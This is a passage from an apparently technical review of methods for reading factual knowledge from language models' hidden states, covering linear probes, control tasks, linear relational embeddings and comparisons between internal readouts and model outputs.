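The tests described so far take the fact from the model's output. A researcher who has the model's weights can also run the model on a subject's name and try to predict the fact from its hidden states. This removes the need to find a good wording for "was born in", because the model does not have to answer a query. These internal readouts also have problems, several of which affect cloze queries too.

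### How causal models recall a fact

To read a fact, one has to know where in the network to look. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two causal models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, complete queries such as "Beats Music is owned by ____" with "Apple". Each layer of these models adds two updates to the hidden state $x_i$ of every token $i$:

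$$x_i^{\ell}=x_i^{\ell-1}+a_i^{\ell}+m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer number. The attention update $a$ brings in information from earlier tokens. The update $m$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. Information about Beats Music can therefore reach the last token, "by", only through attention.

Geva and colleagues describe recall in three stages. In the early layers, the MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state of its last token, such as "Music" in "Beats Music". Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the query. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the requested attribute from the subject's hidden state.

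They tested the first stage by applying the model's output layer to the subject's hidden state, as if the model were about to predict the next word there. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they instead averaged the name's token vectors from before the first layer, the share was 4 percent for GPT-2 XL and 12 percent for GPT-J, so the layers add most of these attributes.

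To find out when information reaches the last token, researchers stopped that token from attending to the subject for several layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words of the query reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the subject's attribute does.

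This account does not cover every answer. Geva and colleagues observed the extraction step in about 70 percent of predictions. They studied only correct answers, and Saynova and colleagues later classified many of GPT-2 XL's correct answers as probably the result of shortcuts.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, that read the relation words and promote typical answers for that relation, largely regardless of the subject. These heads may partly produce the prompt-only distribution. A readout at the last token of the query would pick up these typical answers along with the extracted attribute. But a readout at the subject's last token avoids them if the subject comes before the relation words, because a causal model has not yet processed those words.

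### Linear probes on new subjects

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ as its input. To read birthplaces, a researcher collects the hidden states of people whose birthplaces are known and trains the classifier

$$\hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

to predict them, where $A$ and $b$ are the parameters it learns. The researcher then tests it on other people. If the training set did not include Dante and the probe still answers "Florence" for him, something in his hidden state must point to Florence.

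Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained linear probes on facts from T-REx, the main source of LAMA. Each probe turns the subject's hidden state into a vector and compares it with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. The probe is right if the closest match is the first token of the correct object. At the best layer, the probes were right for 53 to 55 percent of facts in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Always giving the most common answer was right for 14 to 18 percent. On facts about languages spoken, the probes were right about 85 percent of the time.

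These scores are not comparable with LAMA scores, because Ravfogel and colleagues kept only facts for which the correct first token was among the model's top three predictions. A linear probe can read about half of these facts, all of which the model gets right or nearly right, so the scores do not show that the model has stored half of T-REx.

A failed reading does not show that a fact is missing, either. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects, with up to 16 relations. Because the facts were random, a probe could not guess a new subject's attribute from patterns in its training data. When the model could adjust the subjects' vectors during training and the vectors were large enough, linear readouts recovered nearly all the attributes of held-out subjects. This clearly demonstrates that a linear readout can recover stored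 facts.

In a second version, the subjects' vectors stayed at their random starting values. With enough dimensions, the model still learned every fact, but it had to store them in its other weights, so reading the facts from the subjects' vectors worked no better than chance. A probe of those vectors would have found the facts in one model and missed them in the other, although both answered every query correctly. A failed probe, like a failed cloze query, therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

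### What a probe learns from its own training data

A probe is trained on labelled facts, so, like an optimised prompt, it can learn answers from its training data instead of reading them from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which tag.

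They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. The table shows their results in percent.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLP is the most accurate on parts of speech, but it can also learn almost any random labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also learned 71 percent of the random tags. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent, compared with 96.6 on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first).

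Success on random tags may not be due to the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked highly selective by another test still got 74 percent of the random tags right. The explanation offered is that hidden states may themselves contain information that helps with the control task. For example, they record which word they belong to. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. This measure reflects both how hard the labels are to learn and the final accuracy.

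Random labels are less useful for testing a fact probe. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe cannot learn the random tag of a word missing from its training data. Similarly, if researchers assigned each person a random birthplace, a probe tested on new people would score at chance, however much it could memorise. Testing on new people already prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising individuals.

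A probe can still learn patterns that apply to many people, such as Italian-sounding names going with Italian cities, if the subject's hidden state reflects the spelling of the name. Zhong and colleagues' Naive Bayes classifier relied on such patterns.

A better control preserves only the pattern that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer. Hidden states from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the success labels among hidden states at the same position, so that only the effect of position remains. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model,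 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For birthplaces, a similar control could shuffle the answers among people with similar names.

Ravfogel and colleagues report only the most common answer as a baseline for their T-REx probes, but their results on another dataset, compiled with the language model Claude, give some idea of how much a name contributes. They applied the probe at layer 0, where the hidden state contains only the token vectors of the name. They scored each fact as one divided by the rank of the correct answer, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. For facts about people, the average was 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.69 at the best layer. The names, together with the most common answers, therefore account for much of the score. Some of the improvement in later layers may come from the model combining the pieces of a name and recognising it as Italian, rather than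 recalling facts about the person.

### Approximating the model's own computation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, developed a readout that does not train a classifier. For a given relation, the model turns the subject's hidden state $s$ into a final hidden state $o$, from which it predicts the object. Call this computation $F$. It is complicated, but close to a particular subject $s_i$ one can approximate it with its derivative:

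$$F(s)\approx F(s_i)+J_i(s-s_i)$$

The matrix $J_i$, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each coordinate of $o$ changes with each coordinate of $s$. Hernandez and colleagues compute this approximation for eight examples of a relation and average the results:

$$W_r=\frac1n\sum_i J_i\qquad b_r=\frac1n\sum_i\big[F(s_i)-J_is_i\big]\qquad o\approx\beta W_rs+b_r$$

The last formula is the linear relational embedding (LRE). The number $\beta$ corrects for the averaged derivative being too small, and a single value is chosen for each model (2.25 for GPT-J).

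Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates, that $W_r$ swaps them, and that $s=(2,1)$, $b_r=(0,1)$ and $\beta=1$. Then

$$o\approx\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

To score an answer, the model multiplies $o$ by the answer's output vector. If "trumpet" has the vector $(0,1)$ and "guitar" has $(1,0)$, then trumpet scores 3 and guitar scores 1, so the LRE gives trumpet a probability of about 88 percent. For another musician with $s=(1,4)$, the output is $(4,2)$ and the LRE predicts guitar.

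The offset $b_r$ is the same for every subject, and here it favours trumpet. For a musician with $s=(1,1.6)$, the output is $(1.6,2)$ when $\beta$ is 1, so trumpet scores higher. When $\beta$ is 2, the output is $(3.2,3)$ and guitar scores higher. A larger $\beta$ therefore gives the subject more influence relative to the offset. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the subject, but in GPT-J the LRE still matches the model's answer 17 percent of the time on average. This rises to 43 percent when $\beta$ is 1 and to 59 percent when it is 2.25.

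### Faithful to the model, right or wrong

Hernandez and colleagues call an LRE faithful on a subject if it predicts the same first token as the full model, whether or not that token is correct. If a model wrongly predicts that the composer Conti was born in Rome, an LRE that also predicts "Rome" is faithful, and one that predicts the correct answer, "Florence", is not.

The LRE experiments used only facts that the model answered correctly, so every faithful prediction also had the correct first token. This left 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples for GPT-J. The results therefore measure only how well an LRE can read facts that the model already gives in its output.

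They also tested whether the model uses the part of the hidden state that the LRE reads. GPT-J correctly completes "Miles Davis plays the ____" with "trumpet". To change the answer to "guitar", they took the final hidden state $o'$ of a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and inverted the LRE to find how the subject's hidden state should change:

$$\Delta s=W_r^{-1}(o'-o)$$

In practice they use an approximate inverse that leaves out the noisiest directions. After they added $\Delta s$ to the hidden state for Miles Davis, GPT-J wrote that he plays guitar. Edits like this worked 81 percent of the time on average across relations. A probe that only predicts labels cannot provide this kind of evidence, because the model might never use the information the probe finds.

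### Relations that an LRE can and cannot read

The LRE was more than 60 percent faithful to GPT-J on almost half of the 47 relations. The table shows some of the results in percent.

| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city of a country | 24 | 92 | 99 |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88 | 99 |
| Sport that a person plays | 5 | 76 | 94 |
| Native language | 30 | 65 | 87 |
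| Occupation | 31 | 49 | 66 |
| Company headquarters | 163 | 21 | 49 |
| Person's father | 968 | 7 | 28 |
| Company CEO | 287 | 6 | 31 |

GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried, including the LRE, was more than 6 percent faithful for this relation. They suggest that the model computes such answers in a more complicated, nonlinear way. The result for capitals is less certain than it looks, because each trial left only 16 countries for testing.

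Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a way to predict which relations an LRE will decode well without using the relation. They compute averaged derivatives much as an LRE does, but with the neutral prompt "[X] is known for". This gives a ranking, for each subject, of what the model is ready to output about it. They then check how high the model's answer for a relation such as capital or father appears in that ranking.

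For 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the rank correlation between this score and the LRE's faithfulness was 0.74. In six other models it was between 0.43 and 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, applying the output layer directly to the subject's hidden state predicted faithfulness better (a correlation of 0.79 instead of 0.66), so the exact method of reading the subject may matter less than reading it without the relation.

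Rohweder and colleagues suggest that an LRE works when the subject alone already makes the answer prominent. They asked OLMo to write freely about each subject and counted how often the text mentioned the correct object. It mentioned a city's country 96 percent of the time but a person's father only 11 percent. This explanation works less well for individual facts. Within a relation, how highly the neutral reading ranked the model's answer correlated only weakly with how highly the LRE ranked it (median correlation 0.24).

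Rohweder and colleagues counted documents in OLMo's training data and found that linear readouts (LREs) were more faithful for relations whose subjects and objects appear together more often (a correlation of 0.46). The correlation with how often the objects appear at all was higher, at 0.57. If this finding holds, linear readouts work better for facts that are prominent in the training text, which would make them a poor measure of how much a model knows overall.

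### Shortcuts in internal readouts

Elazar and colleagues found that BERT often answers with whatever appears most often near the subject. An LRE could be relying on the same kind of association, so that it extracts "Paris" from the hidden state for France whatever the relation. A good test of this by Rohweder and colleagues uses 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They split each LRE into a part that depends on the subject and a constant part, which they call the anchor, and combined parts from different relations.

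Combining the subject part of the largest-city LRE with the largest-city anchor gave the correct city for 12 of 22 countries. Replacing only the anchor with the one for capitals gave the correct capital, again for 12 countries. The capital anchor alone gave no correct answers. The correct answers must therefore depend on both the country and the relation, which a simple association between words could not achieve. But OLMo itself answered both queries correctly for all 22 countries, so the LREs missed nearly half.

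Guessing from names is harder to rule out. Hernandez and colleagues tested a relation between personal names and birthplaces, which they classify as a bias rather than a fact. The LRE was 92 percent faithful on this relation, slightly higher than for capitals. An LRE can thus reproduce a model's guess from a name as well as it reproduces a stored fact, because it approximates the model's computation in both cases. In general, LREs were much less faithful when applied to the name's token vectors from before the first layer, so most of the results depend on more than the name's spelling.

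A faithful reading is also easier when a relation has few possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues found that such relations tend to have higher faithfulness than the neutral reading would predict. The father, mother and company CEO relations, which have hundreds of possible answers, fall well below the prediction.

Checking only the first token can also count a match when the LRE hasn't identified the answer. For the university a person attended, OLMo's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. An LRE that always produces "University" would match all 54 without identifying any institution. LAMA avoids this problem because its answers are single tokens.

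Hidden states also do not always represent the intended subject, and reading them directly doesn't help when they represent the wrong one. For the actor Barry Sobel, the neutral reading gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to a Brazilian rabbi, Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" gave "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also a term for computer-controlled machine tools. GPT-3 similarly confused Turing with the Turing machine.

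### Changing the wording of the query

Reading a fact from the hidden state at the subject prevents template wording after the subject from changing the answer. A causal model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state for "Dante" is identical in "Dante was born in ____" and "Dante is originally from ____", and a fixed readout gives the same answer for both. Text before the subject can still change the hidden state, as in "The birthplace of Dante is ____" or when worked examples precede the query.

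An LRE also depends on the template used to estimate it. But when Hernandez and colleagues estimated new LREs for GPT-J with several templates per relation, faithfulness barely changed, ranging from 84 to 87 percent for capitals, 78 to 81 percent for sports, and 41 to 46 percent for occupations. As with the outputs that Faghih and colleagues tested, though, similar averages don't show that the answers for individual subjects stayed the same.

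*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) examines how the wording of a question affects a trained probe. The questions cover four properties of whole sentences, such as a sentence's tense or whether it is true. The probe receives the model's hidden state for the sentence without the question and learns to predict the model's answer. Rewording the question leaves the probe's input unchanged, so any difference in the probe's score comes from the model's answers.

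In the test of truth, the model chose between True and False, Valid and Invalid, or Yes and No. The probe predicted Llama 3.1 8B's answers about equally well for all three pairs, but its results for Gemma 2 2B differed substantially between pairs. Another test used a question about which language a sentence is in. Translating that question into Spanish and Italian lowered the probe's score for Gemma by an average of 12.5 points, while for Llama only the Italian translation lowered it, by 6.7 points. Probe results can therefore depend on wording even when they are judged against the model's own answers, because those answers can change with the wording. These tests covered properties of sentences, and the results may differ for facts such as birthplaces.

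The same experiments show that a probe can match a model's answers well even when the model answers poorly. When asked whether sentences were subjective, Llama scored 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.64 it would have scored by always giving the most common label. The probe still matched Llama's answers with a score of 0.88. Matching is also easy when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, as Gemma did for this question.

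### Choosing a layer

The best layer to probe also depends on what is being read. Ravfogel and colleagues' T-REx probes were most accurate about three-quarters of the way through each of the three models. Valer and colleagues found that a sentence's language and tense were already readable in Llama's early layers, while truth and subjectivity were most readable in the middle layers.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the LRE on the relation between a person and the sport they play. It was faithful to GPT-J when they read the subject at layers 7 to 17, but faithfulness dropped sharply after that. They suspect that later layers discard information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. In support of this, when they removed the relation words so that the sport's name came directly after the person's, faithfulness kept rising in the later layers. The next word was then the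 sport itself, so predicting it required the fact.

Whether a relation appears linear also depends on the method used to test it. Valer and colleagues compared their probe with an LRE at the middle layers of both models. The LRE did about as well on truth but missed linear structure that the probe found for other properties, and its results changed considerably with $\beta$. A low LRE score is therefore weak evidence that a relation is nonlinear until someone has also tried a trained probe.

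Trying many layers and settings creates the same problem as trying many templates. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues chose the best of 36 combinations of layer and $\beta$, then reported faithfulness on the same subjects they had used to choose it. They acknowledge that these scores do not measure how well an LRE would do on new subjects. Some relations have as few as 19 subjects, so the best of 36 settings could easily look better than it is.

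## Where outputs and internal readouts disagree about the same facts

Researchers tested most of the readouts in the previous section only on facts that the model answered correctly or nearly correctly. Those results can show that a hidden state contains a fact, but not that it contains facts the model fails to produce. Testing for such facts requires comparing the model's outputs and internal readouts on the same set of facts, including ones the model gets wrong.

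### What makes a comparison fair

The probe and the model should choose from the same answers, because a short list makes any test easier. If the probe chose from five answers while the model had to write its own, the probe would look better even if both relied on the same information.

As with any probe, the test must use subjects that the probe wasn't trained on. For some relations, such as marriage, researchers also have to check that the test subjects don't appear as answers in the training data. If the training data include the fact that Marie Curie married Pierre Curie, they already contain the answer to a test question about whom Pierre married.

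Researchers also have to control for common answers and for names that hint at the answer, because a probe can exploit both even on new subjects. They can compare the probe with a baseline that always gives the most common answer, with the same probe trained on a network with random weights, or with a probe trained on labels shuffled among subjects with similar names. They should also give the model the labelled facts, for example as worked examples in the prompt. Otherwise, they are comparing a trained method with an untrained one.

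Wording affects both tests. Current models often answer one version of a question correctly and fail on another, so a fact can seem hidden just because the question was poorly worded. Both tests should therefore use the same wordings, and if one is judged by its best result out of many, the other should be too. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions.

### Clusters in BERT's hidden states

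Elazar and colleagues examined BERT's hidden states when they introduced ParaRel. They put each subject into each template, ran the model and took the last layer's hidden state at the gap. In a plot of BERT-large's hidden states for capitals, most were close to others from the same template. If the hidden states mainly represented facts, those for the same subject should be close together whatever the template.

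They then used a clustering program to sort the hidden states into groups, once with as many groups as templates and once with as many groups as subjects. The groups matched the templates better than the subjects. Repeating the analysis with objects instead of subjects gave similar results. The correlation between the quality of the clusters and the consistency of the answers was close to zero for every model except one version of BERT-large, where it was about 0.4.

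BERT-large's answers are highly consistent for capitals, the relation in the plot. BERT computes its answers from these hidden states, so they must contain whatever determines the answer. The plot therefore doesn't show that BERT lacks a stable representation of these facts.

A small invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 0 for one template and 10 for another, and the second is 1 for France and −1 for Italy. Hidden states for different countries in the same template are 2 apart, while those for the same country in different templates are 10 apart, so a clustering program groups them by template. A readout that uses only the second coordinate still gets every capital right.

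Elazar and colleagues similarly conclude that only part of the representation explains the model's answers. They do not locate this part or test whether it contains facts that BERT failed to produce, so their analysis is weak evidence about how much BERT has stored.

### Comparing an internal scorer with the model's outputs

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared a trained probe with the model's output probabilities on the same questions and the same candidate answers. They measure knowledge by how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. For a question $q$, they form every pair of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and count how often the correct one gets the higher score $S$:

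$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every output-based score, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. The roughly 1,700 test questions came from Wikidata facts and covered four relations: a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer and a musician's record label. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has a single clear answer. Place of birth failed the second requirement, since a city, a state and a country could all be correct.

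For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and sampled 1,000 more. They added the correct answer from the database if it was not among these, which happened for 64 percent of questions. A second language model judged which answers were correct. Exact string matching would have missed most of the correct answers, which often used a different form of the name.

They then scored the answers in four ways. Two scores used the probability that the model would write the answer, one adjusted for length and one not. For the third, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability that it would say yes. The fourth score, the internal one, came from a linear probe that received the model's hidden state for the question and answer together.

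The table shows some of Gemma's scores for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
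| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, although it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half and scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". A test of whether the probe accepts each answer as correct would have given a different result.

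In all 12 combinations of the three models and four relations, the probe had a higher average $K$ than any output-based score. Its average relative advantage over the best output-based score was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. The best output-based score was always the one based on asking the model to judge the answer. The models could recognise many answers that they were unlikely to write, so part of the gap between scores based on writing an answer and the probe's score is visible in outputs alone. In Llama, this recognition accounts for most of the gap.

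### Correct answers that the models never sampled

For 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Some of these questions, 9 percent of the total, were ones where the probe still ranked the added correct answer above every incorrect one. In 7.2 percent of all questions, the probe did this even though the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent.

Chance cannot explain this. The number of answers the judge had to label implies an average of more than 200 different candidates per question about spouses, so a random ranking would rarely put the correct one first.

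The practical gain was smaller than the 40 percent suggests. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest gave 23.7 percent accuracy, compared with 21.2 percent for the model's ordinary answer and 22.3 percent for the most probable sample. The probe would have reached 32.0 percent if the correct answer had always been among the samples. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$, but its accuracy rose by only one point. The two measures can differ because $K$ counts every pair of answers ranked in the right order, while accuracy depends only on the top-ranked answer.

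### Did the probe learn from its training data?

Unlike the output-based scores, the probe had 2,000 labelled questions to learn from. As with optimised prompts, some of its success might come from those questions instead of from facts stored in the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data and left out questions that contained the expected answer. For the spouse relation, they also made sure that nobody in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse.

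They also trained the probe to compare answers to the same question, because a probe trained on the model's correct and incorrect answers to different questions might only detect whether the model has learned about the subject. They took questions that the model answered correctly and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model produced when sampled more randomly. They did not invent the wrong answers, because they expected invented ones to be so improbable that the probe would learn to detect probability instead of correctness.

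These are good replies to the objection that the probe memorised facts or prefers probable answers. The second possibility is especially unlikely for answers the models never sampled, because those had very low probabilities. However, the researchers did not test whether the other ways of training would have caused the problems they describe. They argue that this does not affect their conclusion, since one working internal score is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists.

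That argument covers only half of their definition. The internal score has to beat every possible output-based score, but they tested only three, with one wording of each question. A better prompt might have helped the model judge the answers, and a correction learned from the same 2,000 questions might also have helped. The results show that these three scores miss information in the hidden states, but another output-based score might still capture it.

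The probe may also have partly learned to prefer names that look like database entries over odd or invented ones. The correct examples in its training data matched the database's spelling, while the wrong ones came from random sampling, which produces more unlikely text. The added correct answers came from the same database. A useful control would add names that are correct answers to other questions, such as other people's spouses. If the probe often ranked those first as well, its success would be weak evidence that the model knows the particular fact.

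A revealing name can also help the probe. The question about the Volvo B58 stayed in the test because it contains "Volvo" but not the full expected answer, "Volvo Buses". Names are less of a problem in questions that ask for an author and probably in those that ask for a spouse, apart from shared surnames. The large number of candidates and the choice of relations make guessing a weaker explanation here than in LAMA, but they do not rule it out for every question.

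### Facts that a model reproduces only in context

Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap without using hidden states, so they could test models whose weights are not public. They count a fact as encoded if the model can complete it in something like its original context, and as known if the model can answer four questions about it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

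Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. With reasoning, this fell to 11 or 12 percent. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model. Larger models had fewer missing facts, but a larger share of their errors involved facts they had encoded.

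The definitions make some gap between encoding and knowing almost inevitable. Encoding a fact requires success on at least one of two tasks, while knowing it requires success on all four questions. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each task and question, independently of the others. It would encode $1-0.1^2=99$ percent of the facts and know $0.9^4\approx66$ percent, even though all were equally hard to pass. Real results are not independent, and the strict test is reasonable if knowing a fact means being able to answer under any wording. But the size of the gap does not measure the share of facts that a model has almost no way of retrieving.

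Other results show that the gap is not just a product of the definitions. Calderon and colleagues tested encoded facts with questions asking for the object and reverse questions asking for the subject. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts when asked for the object and 74 percent when asked for the subject. But when the models could choose from four answers, reverse questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could recognise answers that they had trouble producing, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

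Popularity had a similar effect. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most popular fifth of pages and recalled 84.6 percent of those it encoded. For the least popular fifth, it encoded 94.5 percent and recalled 63.3 percent of those. A wrong answer about a little-known subject therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact, at least if the subject has a Wikipedia page.

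Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but could not otherwise recall, and at most about a fifth of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve stored facts, since the questions do not require several steps of inference. They also found that the answers became more consistently correct, which would not happen if reasoning only produced more varied guesses.

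This explanation is plausible, but a model that encodes 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts leaves only about 40 to 110 unencoded facts for the comparison. Those facts are probably also harder to guess or work out, so reasoning might help less with them for that reason too.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be knowledge that needs the right context. The results of the two studies are compatible, because a probe might detect a fact that the model cannot produce in reply to one question but could produce at the end of a suitable passage. The studies do not show how often this happens, because they used different models and facts.

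### Supplying the first token of the answer

*On the Tip of the Tongue* also tests recall through outputs alone, by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. If the model has stored the answer but began to give a wrong one, this cue might bring out the rest. The study tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Its main results use only questions whose answers have at least two tokens, so the cue is never the whole answer.

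Supplying the correct first token of the answer fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. For all but the three weakest models, the share was between 40 and 50 percent, including for models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, while a general phrase that introduces an answer made no difference. The gain must therefore come from the correct token itself.

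But the correct first token also reveals part of the answer. If the query is about Dante's birthplace and the model continues from "Flor", it could guess "Florence" without having learned anything about Dante. The cue helped more when the first token was longer. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the gains were among the smallest of the seven languages tested.

The study uses a second kind of wrong cue to separate recognition from this sort of guessing. It pairs questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, and tests each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's. The model assigns the two tokens similar probabilities before either is supplied. The test uses questions whose correct first token was not among the model's likely ones. If the cue only narrowed the possible answers, the model should continue from either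 token with about the same confidence. The results are in percent.

| Model | Answer changed by correct cue | Answer changed by wrong cue | More confident after correct cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 78 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 63 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83 | 89 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80 | 83 | 60.0 |

The models changed their answers about as readily after a wrong cue as after a correct one, much as BERT switched to Kiev after a misleading word. A changed answer is therefore not a sign of recall. But the models were more confident after the correct cue for 60 to 67 percent of the questions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This is good evidence that they had some information about the correct answer, though not for every question that the cue corrected.

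Step-by-step reasoning without a cue tended to succeed on the same questions as the cue. With 16 attempts per question, Llama 3.1 8B got at least one correct answer on 77 percent of the errors that the cue had corrected. It did so on 59 percent of all its errors, which implies about 43 percent of those the cue had not corrected. But counting a question as solved after one success in 16 can include lucky guesses, as can counting a fact as known when the model gets it right under at least one template.

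The models could rarely have found the correct start themselves. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and kept the answer to which it assigned the highest confidence. This helped little, because the model usually assigned even higher confidence to its original wrong answer. The information that distinguishes a correct start from a random wrong one is therefore not always enough to overcome the model's own error.

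### Errors that look like recall from the inside

A model may give a wrong answer because that answer is strongly associated with the subject. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but lived and worked in Chicago, so a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of ____" with "Chicago". In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states can be used to distinguish errors like this from correct answers.

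Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model 12,293 cloze queries built from Wikidata facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as driven by an association with the subject. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 fell into this category, and the rest depended less on the subject.

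They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two rows show simple measures that do not use hidden states.

| Information used | Llama, subject-driven errors | Llama, other errors | Mistral, subject-driven errors | Mistral, other errors |
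|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All the methods easily detected errors that depended little on the subject but did much worse on subject-driven errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. A probe that scores 0.93 on the easier errors may therefore be detecting recall. The subject's popularity alone is enough to achieve most of that performance, so a frequency control is necessary.

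This result follows partly from how they classified the errors. They selected subject-driven errors for depending on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so, as expected, attention to the subject cannot separate these errors well from correct answers. They acknowledge this for attention, but point out that altering the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, in separate experiments, also affected these errors and correct answers similarly.

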